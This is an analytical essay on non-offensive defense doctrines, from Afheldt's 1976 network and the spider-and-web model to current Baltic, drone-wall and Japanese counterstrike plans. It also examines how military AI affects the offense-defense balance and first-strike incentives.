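
Horst Afheldt's original network of 1976 consisted only of small teams of "techno-commandos" carrying antitank missiles, with no spiders. Its main weakness was that enemy infantry could clear out the teams and let the tanks through. Critics also complained that it gave up defending the border and could not retake lost ground. Afheldt replied that NATO's existing army could not do those things either, since the same critics insisted that it would hold for only a few days without nuclear weapons. He nevertheless offered a version with some armored units in 1983.

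Norbert Hannig, a lieutenant colonel, proposed a fire barrier instead. Missiles and other long-range weapons would make a strip along the border impassable, so the fighting would not have to spread across the country. The plan appealed to people who lived near the border, but it depended on advanced weapons working as expected and included no mobile force to deal with an enemy who broke through.

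Albrecht von Müller's plan combined a fire zone, a belt of light infantry 25 kilometers deep, and heavy armored forces behind it. Conetta and Knight doubted that this would reassure the East. The armored units would be more dispersed than NATO's existing ones but not much less numerous, and only a thin layer of infantry would stand between them and the border. The fire zone would extend up to 50 kilometers into East Germany. Such a plan could defend well without doing much to ease the other side's fears.

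Other proposals called for a tank-free zone, in which both sides would keep their tanks a set distance from the border so that neither could attack without a long, visible approach. The zone works well in quiet times because it provides warning. In a severe crisis, each side would worry that the other's tanks would return first and might send its own forward as a precaution. NATO already faced the same dilemma with its mechanized battalions, but here the tanks would have farther to travel and sending them would break an agreement. A zone is safest if the forces that remain in it can hold without the tanks, so it needs something like a web.

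The design Møller calls the "missing link" leaves most of an army as it is but removes one component that an attack requires, such as mobile air defense or bridging equipment. This is much cheaper than rebuilding the whole army and easier for soldiers to accept. It is also the easiest design to reverse, because a government can buy the missing component or borrow it from an ally. The component removed should therefore be one that takes a long time to replace and that the defender can do without at home.

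The only aircraft the SAS ruled out were those meant for deep strikes, and its plan gave every web battalion an air-defense platoon. Advocates generally preferred ground-based missiles and short-range interceptors, scattered over many sites in keeping with the no-target principle. At sea they favored mines, missile batteries on shore and small missile boats over aircraft carriers and landing ships. Such a navy suits a country like Denmark better than one like Japan or Britain, which has to protect shipping far from its coast. Interceptors are hard to confine to defense, since the same fighters can escort a country's own bombers into foreign territory.

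### New proposals for Europe and East Asia

*Europäische Verteidigung* (Mengelkamp and Vincent 2026), first published in English in the journal *Global Policy*, is the most direct attempt to bring these designs back. Mengelkamp and Vincent argue that NATO has absorbed an American preference for maneuver warfare, which aims to win quickly by disrupting the enemy's decisions and cohesion rather than by destroying its forces. A defender who fights this way may give up ground at first and counterattack later to recover it. They want European governments to prepare a "dynamic positional defense" instead, in which troops hold prepared positions and wear the attacker down while mobile units fight among those positions.

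They give three reasons specific to Europe. The Baltic states will not agree to abandon towns to Russian troops, even briefly, after the killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. A large counteroffensive into Russia could lead to nuclear war. Maneuver warfare also depends on surveillance systems and long-range weapons that the United States largely provides. If the United States left NATO, Europeans would need at least ten years to replace them. Milevski (2024), in *Manoeuvre Warfare in the Baltic*, had already concluded that political and tactical conditions there favor static defense.

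Mengelkamp and Vincent expect less from reassurance than the Germans of the 1980s did. They regard Russia as a state that wants to change borders, and they value the older designs for how they handle conventional defense under the threat of nuclear war, not because being defensive is good in itself. For them, the political benefit of a defensive posture lies mostly within the alliance, where governments and voters wary of confronting Russia would find it easier to support. Such an army might still make a Russian first strike less tempting, but their case does not depend on that.

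Mengelkamp and Vincent give no numbers of battalions or weapons, and they call the spider-and-web model a source of ideas rather than a blueprint. Its closest real-world equivalent is the Baltic Defence Line, a system of obstacles, mines and dispersed strongpoints that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are building along their eastern borders. Mobile NATO forces are supposed to defeat an attacker whom the line has worn down, though Mengelkamp and Vincent find it unclear how the fixed and mobile parts will work together. They also leave open whether a web could still hide its mobile units from drones and precision weapons. This may be the most important technical question about the model today, because if the enemy can destroy those units on their way to the fight, the web will have no mobile support, like Afheldt's techno-commandos.

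Their article is part of a research project on non-nuclear deterrence at the London School of Economics (LSE). According to LSE's *Investigating Non-nuclear Deterrence*, NATO's science and technology organization funded the project's workshop on emerging technologies. The project's final report, *From Nuclear Deterrence to Democratic Resilience* (Kaldor, Ossa and Vincent, 2025), recommends that NATO study the layered drone defenses that Ukraine is building along its front. It also warns against expecting drones to replace soldiers. Ukraine's drone units need many people and compete with the infantry for them. A modern web would therefore still need a large number of people, a need the SAS met with several hundred thousand West German reservists.

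In East Asia, related proposals are called "active denial." Eric Heginbotham and Richard Samuels proposed it for Japan in *Active Denial* (2018), and the Quincy Institute, an American research organization that favors military restraint, developed a version for US forces in the region in 2022. Under both proposals, forces would disperse, move often and protect their bases so that they could survive an opening missile attack and then deny China a quick victory. They would rely less on early strikes against the Chinese mainland. Active denial follows the no-target principle closely, but it is not a defense-only posture, because Japan would keep aircraft and submarines able to fight well beyond its coast and the United States would keep its long-range forces.

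### The eastern-flank concept

Planners at US Army Europe and Africa have developed the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, which resembles a web without people. In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), Rosenberg, the lieutenant colonel who led the work, expects that Russia could rebuild its army and threaten NATO within about two years of the end of fighting in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia assembled between 150,000 and 190,000 soldiers on Ukraine's borders under the cover of exercises, and NATO would need much longer to gather a force of that size. Rosenberg thinks Moscow would try to seize some territory before the allies could agree on a response, then use nuclear threats to keep it.

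The planners want to fill a strip along NATO's eastern border with uncrewed systems, divided into three zones. In the detection zone, sensors on the ground and in the air would find and track Russian forces. In the disruption zone, attack drones and other cheap weapons would break up their formations. In the destruction zone, artillery, missiles and longer-range drones would attack what remained. Finnish, Polish, Baltic, German and Dutch units, among others, would carry out most of these tasks, and a shared data network would let one country's weapons engage targets that another country's sensors had found.

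Much like the web, the uncrewed strip would slow the invader, wear him down and show where he was going. In the SAS model, the mobile forces have to stay in the web because they depend on it. In the American concept, the strip reduces Russia's numerical advantage until NATO's mobile forces can maneuver, and those forces don't have to stay in the strip.

Rosenberg says that people often mistake the initiative for a purely defensive concept, and that its real deterrent value comes from NATO's ability to maneuver and threaten something Russia values. He also calls it "a new version of Air-Land Battle," the American deep-strike doctrine of 1982.

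The initiative also includes a plan to destroy three groups of Russian air-defense and missile systems that could keep NATO reinforcements away. NATO would find their parts with persistent surveillance and overwhelm them with large numbers of cheap long-range drones. The plan makes military sense because the small forces at the border may not hold without help. But it also creates a first-strike incentive, since Russian commanders who expected to lose these systems in the first hours would have reason to use them early. An uncrewed zone that only defended the border would not create this problem.

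### The drone wall

European leaders meeting in Copenhagen in October 2025 announced a more limited plan, the "drone wall," after a series of drone flights into European airspace. It would be a network of sensors, jammers and weapons to detect, track and stop drones along NATO's eastern borders. Lee explains that national governments would own the separate systems, while the European Union would help them buy compatible equipment and connect it to NATO's air defenses. The European Commission's defense plan for the years to 2030 puts anti-drone capabilities at the top of its priorities, according to Eyes on Europe's *The European Drone Defence Initiative*.

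Lee wrote at the time that drones able to intercept other drones had proved very difficult to build. That has changed quickly. By July 2026 the US Army had an interceptor called Merops in Poland and Romania, and had sent it to the Middle East within days of an American operation starting there.

The drone wall comes closest of the current plans to being non-offensive, because it cannot seize territory and does not need to strike targets in Russia. But it could not defend a country on its own, since it would stop drones but not tanks or infantry. Its effect on a rival would also depend on the country's other forces, because a government with a large armored force and long-range missiles behind the wall could attack with less fear of retaliation.

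The naval counterpart for Taiwan is an American concept called "Hellscape," in which large numbers of uncrewed boats and aircraft would attack an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. Rosenberg regards it as the same idea applied to water, because both concepts are meant to defeat an attacker who hopes to win quickly through superior numbers. Short-range drones kept on Taiwan for this purpose would be of little use for invading China, unlike the American ships and aircraft that might fight alongside them.

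### What AI would do in a modern web

The 1988 plan already included automated bazookas to cover minefields and automated sensors to direct fire onto them. AI would take over more of the work the SAS assigned to infantry teams and their commanders.

Sensing would probably change most. The eastern-flank planners want acoustic, infrared and optical sensors along the border and long-endurance drones above it, which would produce far more data than people could monitor. Software can search that data and pick out a tank among trucks, or a drone among birds. In 1990 Conetta and Knight worried that headquarters would be overwhelmed by information, and AI could help with that. But the software is also a new target for deception, because an invader can feed it false signals like those the SAS planned to use against invaders.

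Once a sensor has detected something, another system has to examine it more closely, and a weapon within range has to receive the target's position. Soldiers call this cueing. In the SAS plan, people did it over buried cables. AI could compare every available weapon with every known target and suggest the best match within seconds, including matches across national borders. Fast cueing is particularly important for a dispersed army because its troops have to concentrate their fire while staying spread out.

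Interception is difficult because of the number of targets. Russia has sent hundreds of drones at Ukraine in a single wave, and a defender who needed a trained pilot for each interceptor would soon run out of pilots. AI guidance already allows some drones to lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred meters by themselves, so jamming the radio link at that stage no longer stops them. Defending against a swarm that coordinates its own movements would require interceptors that can divide the targets among themselves, with people supervising the group.

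The spiders have to drive through their own side's minefields, often in a hurry. If a commander could switch mines on and off remotely, software could open a lane for a friendly battalion and close it behind the last vehicle. It could also distinguish tanks from tractors and keep the field inactive in peacetime. Mines that stay where engineers put them are among the least threatening weapons a country can own. But the SAS also wanted mines that rockets could scatter at short notice, and an attacker can use those to protect the flanks of an advance.

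All of this depends on communications, which an invader will try to cut. Buried cables help the fixed positions but not the mobile units, and drones on cables have a limited range. The SAS planned for its battalions to keep fighting when they lost contact with headquarters. Each sector of a modern web could likewise keep its own computers, maps and orders, so that its sensors and weapons would still work together if the wider network failed.

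Governments would then have to decide what the weapons may do when they lose contact with their human operators. If the weapons stop firing, an invader can disable much of the defense by jamming it. If they keep firing, they become fully autonomous weapons and may hit refugees or a patrol that has strayed across the border. Rosenberg lists what autonomous systems should be authorized to do among the problems still to solve, and Lee points out that the European Union wants humans to remain responsible for life-and-death decisions.

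A defender's advantage over an invader here is that he knows the ground in advance. He could limit unsupervised fire to minefields and other strips of his own territory that civilians have left. This helps less in populated areas. Estonia could hardly evacuate Narva, a city on the Russian border, every time tension rose.

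## The argument that defense needs the power to counterattack

Military critics thought that giving up the deep counterattack would deprive defense of much of its strength. Like the advocates of non-offensive defense, they appealed to Carl von Clausewitz.

### Clausewitz on striking back

Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, reconstructs Clausewitz's reasoning for the claim that defense is the stronger form of war. Clausewitz called a wholly passive defense absurd. He thought both sides in a war attack and defend, but in a different order. The defender waits and then strikes, while the attacker strikes first and then has to hold what he has taken. The claim that defense is stronger therefore means that it is better to attack second.

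Clausewitz thought the decisive advantages in battle were terrain, surprise and attacking from several sides. Terrain helps only the defender. The other two can help either side, but they work best in a counterattack, after the enemy has worn himself out. Over a whole campaign, the defender also has his fortresses and the support of the population, while the invader grows weaker as he advances because he has to garrison towns, guard a lengthening supply line and replace the sick and wounded. Unless the invader wins quickly, he reaches what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where he is too weak to go on but has not yet prepared his positions for defense. If the defender cannot attack at that moment, the invader has time to dig in.

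This is a strong argument against a purely static defense, such as Horst Afheldt's original network of infantry teams, but a weaker one for invading the attacker's country. Clausewitz accepted that a victorious defender might carry his counterattack across the border, but terrain, fortresses and a friendly population help him only at home. Once across, he becomes an invader and starts to weaken as the original attacker did.

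Clausewitz also advised the defender to retreat into the interior before the main battle, so that the attacker would exhaust himself. West Germany could not accept that. *Forward Defence in the Cold War* (Gasper and Mugele, 2025) describes how NATO moved its planned defense line from the Rhine in 1957 almost to the East German border by 1969, to keep a war off as much West German soil as possible. The Warsaw Pact had about 32,200 main battle tanks in Europe in 1987, against NATO's 17,900. With fewer tanks and no room to retreat, NATO had good reason to seek depth on the Warsaw Pact's side of the border.

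### Huntington's case for retaliation

In 1983 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed that NATO answer a Soviet invasion with a prompt conventional offensive into Eastern Europe. *Military Strategy in Transition* (Dunn, 1984) collected several assessments of the proposal.

Huntington wanted to deter a Soviet attack. If NATO could only block an invasion, a Soviet leader could estimate in advance what failure would involve. At worst, he would lose part of his army and end up where he started. NATO also threatened to use nuclear weapons, but this threat became harder to believe as the Soviet arsenal grew. Huntington wanted a punishment that NATO could carry out with conventional forces, so he proposed threatening Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Soviet leaders valued that control highly and could not be sure that Polish or Czechoslovak troops would fight to preserve it.

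The threat of a counterattack across the border might also help on the battlefield, even if NATO never carried it out. A Soviet commander who knew that NATO would stop at the border could leave his own side almost unguarded and send every division forward. If NATO might cross, he would have to keep some divisions back to guard it.

In a hypothetical case, an attacker with 15 divisions faces a defender with ten, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, which is roughly Davis's break-even point for Central Europe. The defender takes two divisions out of the line to prepare an offensive, leaving eight. If the attacker then keeps five divisions at home to guard against it, he attacks with ten, and the ratio falls to 1.25 to 1. If he keeps only three at home, the ratio stays at 1.5 to 1, and the defender has gained nothing. For the offensive to be worth preparing, each division the defender sets aside has to tie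 down more than one and a half of the attacker's.

The same divisions would have made a crisis more dangerous, because an army that can invade in response to an attack can also invade first. In Schelling's model, Huntington's plan would have increased what Moscow stood to lose by waiting. Grin and Unterseher cited a historical study by John Mearsheimer, no advocate of non-offensive defense, as evidence that retaliatory forces are counterproductive in preventing war. According to Mengelkamp and Vincent, the West German government also rejected such an offensive, insisting that NATO would not attack into Warsaw Pact territory.

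### Hitting the reserves before they arrive

Two official doctrines of the early 1980s had more influence than Huntington's proposal. The US Army adopted AirLand Battle in 1982, and NATO developed a related concept, Follow-on Forces Attack (FOFA). Both responded to the Soviet practice of attacking in waves, or echelons. A defender might stop the first wave and then lose to the fresh divisions behind it. Under FOFA, aircraft and missiles would hit those divisions on the roads and railways before they reached the front.

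The square law of combat explains why even a delay could matter. If both sides' units are equally good, and strength grows with the square of numbers, 15 defending units lose to 20 attackers who arrive together, since 15² is 225 and 20² is 400. If the attackers arrive in two waves of ten, the defender can beat them one after the other:

15² − 10² − 10² = 25 = 5²

He wins with five units left. FOFA therefore did not have to destroy the second wave, only to keep it from arriving on time.

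AirLand Battle added a ground attack. NATO had planned to spread most of its units along the border. American planners now wanted larger armored reserves, which would strike the flanks and rear of the invading force early. They hoped to disorient the enemy and break up its formations before having to defeat them head-on.

Conetta and Knight thought in 1990 that both doctrines required more than the equipment could do. NATO's new radar aircraft would not reliably track targets more than about 80 kilometers behind the front, and the long-range weapons then available could hit a bridge but not a moving tank. NATO's own planners expected to lose one plane for every Warsaw Pact plane they destroyed on the ground. The armored reserves were also cumbersome. In a 1987 exercise, an American corps marched more slowly than the Third Army had when it went to relieve Bastogne in December 1944.

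The objections about sensors and weapons are weaker now because satellites and drones can find vehicles far behind the front. But the invader also has drones, and Mengelkamp and Vincent point out that an armored force massing for a counterattack now risks being found and attacked in its assembly area. Technology has thus made the long-range fire in these doctrines more practical and the tank counterattacks riskier.

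### Five objections and the replies

Critics' main complaint about non-offensive defense was that it leaves the initiative to the attacker, who picks the day and the place and can pick again if his first attempt fails. Grin and Unterseher replied that the critics were confusing initiative with movement. They defined initiative as shaping the situation so that the enemy has to react, which a web full of obstacles, decoys and hidden fire can do without moving. They added that a large offensive depends on many small successes, which the web would deny. This is a reasonable answer for the fighting after the invader has entered the web, but he can still choose when to start the war, and he can still break it off and rebuild.

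That freedom is greater if his own country is safe. A strict rule against deep strikes would protect the invader's airfields, depots and missile launchers, giving him a sanctuary from which to keep firing. Grin and Unterseher answered that nuclear weapons largely create this sanctuary anyway, since an army that counterattacked into Soviet-held territory would have to allow for nuclear retaliation, even if retaliating were irrational. Mengelkamp and Vincent make the same argument about Russia today, saying that no NATO offensive could realistically reach Moscow and that a defeated Russian army could withdraw across the border to recover. They also warn that attacks on Russian missile brigades, radars and command posts might hit systems that also serve nuclear forces.

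Their reply is convincing about armored offensives but less convincing about single strikes on an airfield or an ammunition dump. Ukraine has carried out many such strikes on Russia, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response. The reply fails altogether when the aggressor has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

Another objection concerns concentration. A web has to be thin to cover a whole country, and an attacker can bring most of his army against one part of it. Frederick Lanchester, the British engineer who devised the square law, illustrated the danger with the battle of Trafalgar, where he credited Nelson with 40 ships against 46. In a single general engagement, Nelson's fleet would have lost. If he sent 32 ships against half the enemy line, while his other eight held off the rest, the sum changed to

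32² + 8² = 1,088 against 23² + 23² = 1,058

and he won with about five ships left. Biddle notes that attempts to confirm the law from real battles have been inconclusive, but generals worried about the same thing. John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, put the front of a defending division at 40 to 60 kilometers. With fewer divisions than that required, he said, NATO would have to give ground while it looked for the main attack, and keep a strong mobile reserve to strike it.

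Conetta and Knight replied that NATO needed so many heavy divisions because it used them both to watch the border and to counterattack. If static infantry covered the ground, fewer armored units would be needed to concentrate where the enemy did. The web of infantry would also give earlier warning of armored groups trying to slip through the gaps. The political scientist Barry Posen observed that an attacker who drives deeper has to use more and more of his troops to guard the sides of the bulge he has made, which helps their case. But the defender also has to station troops around the bulge, and they may be spread too thin to hold it. The defender still needs mobile units that can attack, so on this point the designers of the spider-and-web model had already conceded much of what their critics wanted.

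The hardest objection to answer is that a defense-only army cannot retake lost land. Afheldt replied that NATO's existing army couldn't either, which criticized NATO but did not defend his own plan. The armored units of the spider-and-web model can counterattack only where the web still works, and in a province that the enemy has held for a month, the depots are empty and the cables are cut. The units' dependence on the web reassures the neighbor, but it would also make it harder to liberate the defender's own towns. Extra trucks and mobile radios would solve this problem but would also let the army cross the border.

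Mengelkamp and Vincent draw the opposite lesson from the difficulty of retaking land. They argue that any army attacking an enemy who has had time to dig in will suffer such heavy losses that the defender should focus on not losing the land. *On Rebooting An Army*, an essay on a war game about a crisis on NATO's eastern flank, describes three options for the defender once the enemy has secured a corridor: launch a counteroffensive with heavy losses, begin a long campaign to deny the enemy use of it, or accept that the corridor is lost. A stronger offensive force gives the counteroffensive a better chance, but its losses would still be heavy.

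Finally, a country whose army cannot fight abroad cannot rescue an ally. Møller's multinational force was one answer. Another is to send help before the war, using forces unsuited to invasion. Conetta and Knight thought that American light infantry divisions could reinforce the static web. NATO did something similar with heavy forces during the Cold War, when it placed Dutch, British, Belgian, American and West German corps side by side along the front. An invader would have been at war with most of the alliance within hours, and the allied troops would already have been in place. This approach works only if the threatened country admits foreign troops in peacetime and its allies are willing to keep them there.

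### Three accounts of what makes a force offensive

Both schools make claims about which forces are offensive and which are not. Biddle's review, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, looked for a theory that could settle the matter. He went through the classical strategists, the mathematics of combat and the policy debates of the 1980s, and found three rival accounts:

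- **Weapon mix:** A force is offensive to the extent that it consists of tanks, heavy artillery and ground-attack aircraft, and defensive to the extent that it relies on infantry, mines, antitank weapons and fortifications.
- **Numbers:** An attack succeeds when the attacker greatly outnumbers the defender, or when the defender has too few troops for the length of his front.
- **Method of use:** A deep defense that counterattacks makes invasion hard, and a shallow, passive one makes it easy, whatever the weapons.

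No one had properly tested any of these theories. Biddle found that most writers had not stated their claims clearly enough for evidence to refute them. Those who blamed the weapons had trouble defining them. Defining a tank as a tracked, armored vehicle with a turret and a gun of about 75 millimeters would include the Soviet BMP infantry carrier of the 1980s. Some writers called a weapon defensive because it slowed an advance and then measured offensiveness by the speed of the advance, which is circular.

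The computer models of the period were precise, but analysts had adjusted them over the years until the results matched their professional judgment of NATO and Warsaw Pact armies. Nobody knew whether the models would still be right about a completely different kind of army. This undermines confident predictions that a web would hold or that it would collapse.

The lack of a theory mattered because governments were negotiating over these forces. Jonathan Dean, a former American arms-control negotiator, told a congressional committee that NATO would become more defensive if it made radical cuts in its tanks, artillery and attack aircraft and built up its infantry, obstacles and minefields. Galvin told the same committee that a defender needs the same abilities as an attacker. He judged whether the Soviet army was offensive by how it supplied its tanks, where it put the supplies and what it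 practiced in exercises, rather than by how many tanks it had.

Galvin's tests are close to those of Møller, who also judged the army as a whole, though the two men wanted very different armies. The account based on method of use counts against designs from both camps. Afheldt's network had depth but could not counterattack, and NATO's line along the border had too little depth. The spider-and-web model has both depth and the ability to counterattack. The account does not require the counterattack to cross a border, so it supports Clausewitz more than Huntington.

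### Japan's counterstrike missiles

Japan has gone furthest in giving up a declared defense-only posture. For decades it followed what it calls an exclusively defense-oriented policy and left long-range strikes to the United States. In December 2022 its cabinet decided to acquire a "counterstrike capability," meaning weapons that can hit bases in an enemy's territory.

Japan's first long-range missiles for counterattack entered service on 31 March 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Deploys Long-Range Missiles as Counterstrike Capability* (2026) reported that the army had stationed an upgraded Type-12 antiship missile at Camp Kengun in the southwest and a gliding missile for defending remote islands at Camp Fuji. The new Type-12 can fly about 1,000 kilometers, five times as far as the original and far enough to reach mainland China, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Japan deploys its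 first long-range missiles* (2026). Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said it would strengthen deterrence in the most severe security environment since World War II. Residents protested outside Camp Kengun, which is close to homes.

The military argument is that if Japan cannot strike an enemy's missile launchers, they have a sanctuary. An enemy with enough missiles could exhaust Japan's interceptors and keep firing until it ran out. The Japanese government does not think it has abandoned its defense-oriented policy. Its *National Defense Strategy*, issued the same month as the cabinet's decision, reaffirms that policy and the promise not to become a threat to other countries, and it rules out pre-emptive strikes.

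China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), said instead that the missiles' range showed their "offensive potential." It mentioned a version of the gliding missile with a range of 2,000 kilometers and warned that Japan might fire first if it believed an attack was coming. The report is propaganda, but it identifies a real problem. Japanese governments have long held that an attack can begin before the first missile lands, once the enemy has set about launching it, so a Chinese commander cannot know how Tokyo would judge his preparations in a crisis.

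How much this adds to China's incentive to strike first depends on the number of batteries. A few cannot disarm China, so they hardly increase what China would lose by waiting. But they are worth destroying early, and the no-target principle was meant to avoid presenting such targets. They can also sink an invasion fleet at long range, a task most advocates of non-offensive defense would accept.

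### Long-range strike and maneuver in Europe

European governments are moving in the same direction, though more slowly. France, Germany, Italy and Poland started the European Long-Range Strike Approach (ELSA) in 2024 to develop missiles together, and Britain and Germany announced in May 2025 that they would build a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Money has become less of an obstacle. According to Brussels Signal's *Long-range strike is Europe’s best defence* (2026), which favors such weapons, military spending by NATO's European members rose faster in 2025 than at any time since the 1950s. Mengelkamp and Vincent still expect no ground-launched cruise missile from ELSA before the early 2030s.

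Mengelkamp and Vincent object more broadly to NATO's doctrine of maneuver warfare. The doctrine draws heavily on the German victory over France in 1940, which its American proponents attributed to faster German decisions. Mengelkamp and Vincent reply that the French made their fatal mistake, the plan to advance into Belgium and the Netherlands, before the Germans attacked. They also argue that the doctrine appealed to American officers after Vietnam because it gave them an area of war to run without politicians. That was never possible in Europe, because any large operation there raised the question of nuclear weapons.

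The doctrine's original purpose has also partly disappeared. *The Relevance Of Positional Warfare In The Manoeuvrist Approach*, which argues that Western armies should relearn how to fight from fixed positions, traces the doctrine to a debate in NATO about how to beat the Warsaw Pact's larger armies. Gasper and Mugele's figures for 2024 show that NATO had far more active soldiers than Russia and Belarus combined. But 38% of NATO's soldiers were American, and nobody can be sure how many of them would come to Europe in a war.

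Walshe (2025), in *A European way of war*, has the same doubt about the United States but concludes that Europe should keep NATO's maneuver doctrine and fill the gaps in its forces so that it can fight that way alone. This might end a war quickly if the missing equipment arrives in time. Mengelkamp and Vincent don't expect a quick end. They want NATO to have at least a "Plan B" for stopping a Russian advance early and then wearing the Russian army down. They admit that such a war would probably be long and devastating, but hope that the prospect of it will deter Russia from starting one.

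## The argument that AI defeats a defense-only posture

Military critics of the 1980s thought a defense-only army would be too weak. The newer objection, about AI, would apply even to an army strong enough to hold its border. Its first claim is that AI makes defensive forces look the same as offensive ones, so a government can no longer reassure its rival by giving up the means of attack. Its second is that AI increases the reward for attacking first, so a crisis would be dangerous even between two states with defensive armies.

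The argument that offensive and defensive forces look the same draws on two sources. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* points out that militaries can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes many AI algorithms as innately dual-use. The argument that AI rewards the first mover draws on *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) and the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the report of a Harvard study group. All four works are about military AI in general rather than non-offensive defense, and Kallenborn thinks AI's overall effect on attack and defense is still unclear.

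### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, combined his two variables in a table of four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look the same** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may be able to be secure together |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and states get warning of it | Doubly stable |

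Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, in which even peaceful states have reason to strike first. In the doubly stable world, a peaceful state has no reason to buy offensive weapons, so a state that buys them reveals that it plans to attack. He thought most of history came closest to a world in which attacking is usually harder than defending but the same armies can do both.

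Advocates of non-offensive defense were aiming for the lower right cell, the doubly stable world. If AI makes offensive and defensive forces look alike, it moves states up a row, and if it gives attack the advantage, it moves them to the left. States reach the doubly dangerous world only if both changes happen. If the forces look alike but defense keeps the advantage, states end up where Jervis thought they had usually been, with a security dilemma that careful governments can manage.

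Governments' beliefs about whether a technology favors attack can matter as much as the technology itself. By 1914, trenches and machine guns had given defense a large advantage, and Jervis argued that Europe could have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood this. Instead, they expected a short war that favored whoever moved first. Governments could make the same mistake about AI, believing that it favors attack when it does not.

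### Criticism of the offense-defense balance

Between the world wars, diplomats argued about which weapons were offensive and which were defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis preferred the answer of the British foreign secretary, John Simon, that some cases are clear even if the line between the two is blurred. Fixed guns and fortifications are mostly defensive because they cannot move into enemy territory. Antiaircraft missiles are harder to classify, since Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield. Even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their policies once new fortifications kept France out of Germany.

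Critics also disagree about what the balance measures. Jervis included both the cost of offsetting a rival's spending on attack and any advantage from striking first. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later separated the two and used "balance" only for the cost. For example, no country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, but neither side gains by striking first if the other can retaliate. Similarly, AI could make attack cheaper without creating an advantage from striking first.

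James Fearon has suggested that an advantage for attack might discourage war on land, because it makes the outcome riskier and cautious leaders avoid risk. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) describes a more basic disagreement between defensive realists, who think a state may be able to infer a rival's intentions from its military posture, and offensive realists, who think such signals are useless because aggressors have reason to look peaceful. But some signals, such as scrapping river-crossing equipment, are hard to fake.

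### Software that works on both sides of a border

A defensive drone's software has at least three parts that an attacker could also use. A perception model finds a tank in a camera image, an autopilot flies the drone to a set of coordinates, and a planning system decides which drone should attack which tank. None of them depends on whose territory the tank is in. A line on a digital map may be all that keeps the drone on its own side of the border, and a rival cannot see that line or know how easily the owner could move it.

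Armed forces already use the same systems for both attack and defense. According to Kallenborn, most autonomous weapons so far have been used for tactical defense, such as the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The same guns can protect an invasion fleet. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an American uncrewed aircraft that accompanies crewed ones and can either defend them or carry out attacks too risky for a pilot. The Belfer Center study group reports that Ukraine used commercial data software to locate Russian troops during the liberation of Kherson. An invader could use such software to help capture a city.

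Jervis was optimistic partly because he expected peaceful states to get warning of aggression, since an aggressor first has to acquire offensive weapons, which takes time and is hard to hide. AI undermines this reason for optimism because a software change may be quick and invisible.

Advocates of non-offensive defense can reply that they have always judged a posture as a whole rather than by its parts. A drone that trails 20 kilometers of cable cannot reach a distant capital, whatever software it carries, and a fixed gun cannot advance even if AI aims it. Software can conceal the most about a force when the hardware could already attack, as with a long-range drone programmed to stay within its owner's borders. A government that wants to look defensive can therefore limit range, transport and fuel, which a rival can observe, instead of relying on promises about code.

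AI may make even these physical limits less informative. An invading army needs trucks, and Kallenborn notes that autonomous convoys could help an attacker supply troops, though they might perform badly in an ambush. Jervis observed that governments worry more about a neighbor's new transport facilities when the facilities have no commercial value. Self-driving trucks do have commercial value, so a rival would learn little from seeing a country buy thousands of them.

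### Does AI reward the side that moves first?

One argument is that if a state's weapons can choose targets and fire within seconds, its rival has less time to find out whether an alarm is real. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it never intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without knowing that it has crossed a rival's red line. They argue that fighting at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation, and so could automation bias, the tendency of operators to defer to a machine's judgment.

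Schelling's model supports part of this argument, since governments that act on weaker evidence make each other more dangerous. The effect of AI is still conjecture. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and note that accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. They also think good automation could process warnings sooner and give leaders more time to decide. The result would depend on whether governments used the extra time to check the alarm or to fire sooner.

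Another argument is that large numbers of cheap weapons make surprise attacks easier. The Warsaw Pact would have had to call up its reservists before invading, and NATO would have noticed. The Belfer Center group expects autonomous weapons to let states project power without mobilizing on a large scale, and thinks coordinated swarms could overwhelm even advanced air defenses.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model of missile defense that shows why numbers matter. An attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship, and the defender fires *D* interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

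*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose *Q* is 1, *P* is 80%, and the defender has one interceptor for every missile. Ten missiles then produce two hits on average, and 100 missiles produce 20, even though the defender has ten times as many interceptors. A ship that could survive five hits would probably survive the smaller attack but not the larger one. With two interceptors for each missile, the larger attack would produce only four hits on average.

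The evidence for the advantage of mass therefore comes from models, while recent wars have shown that cheap drones can reach valuable targets. The claim that a surprise drone attack could disarm a country with dispersed forces is still conjecture. The ship in the example is the kind of concentrated target that advocates of non-offensive defense want to avoid.

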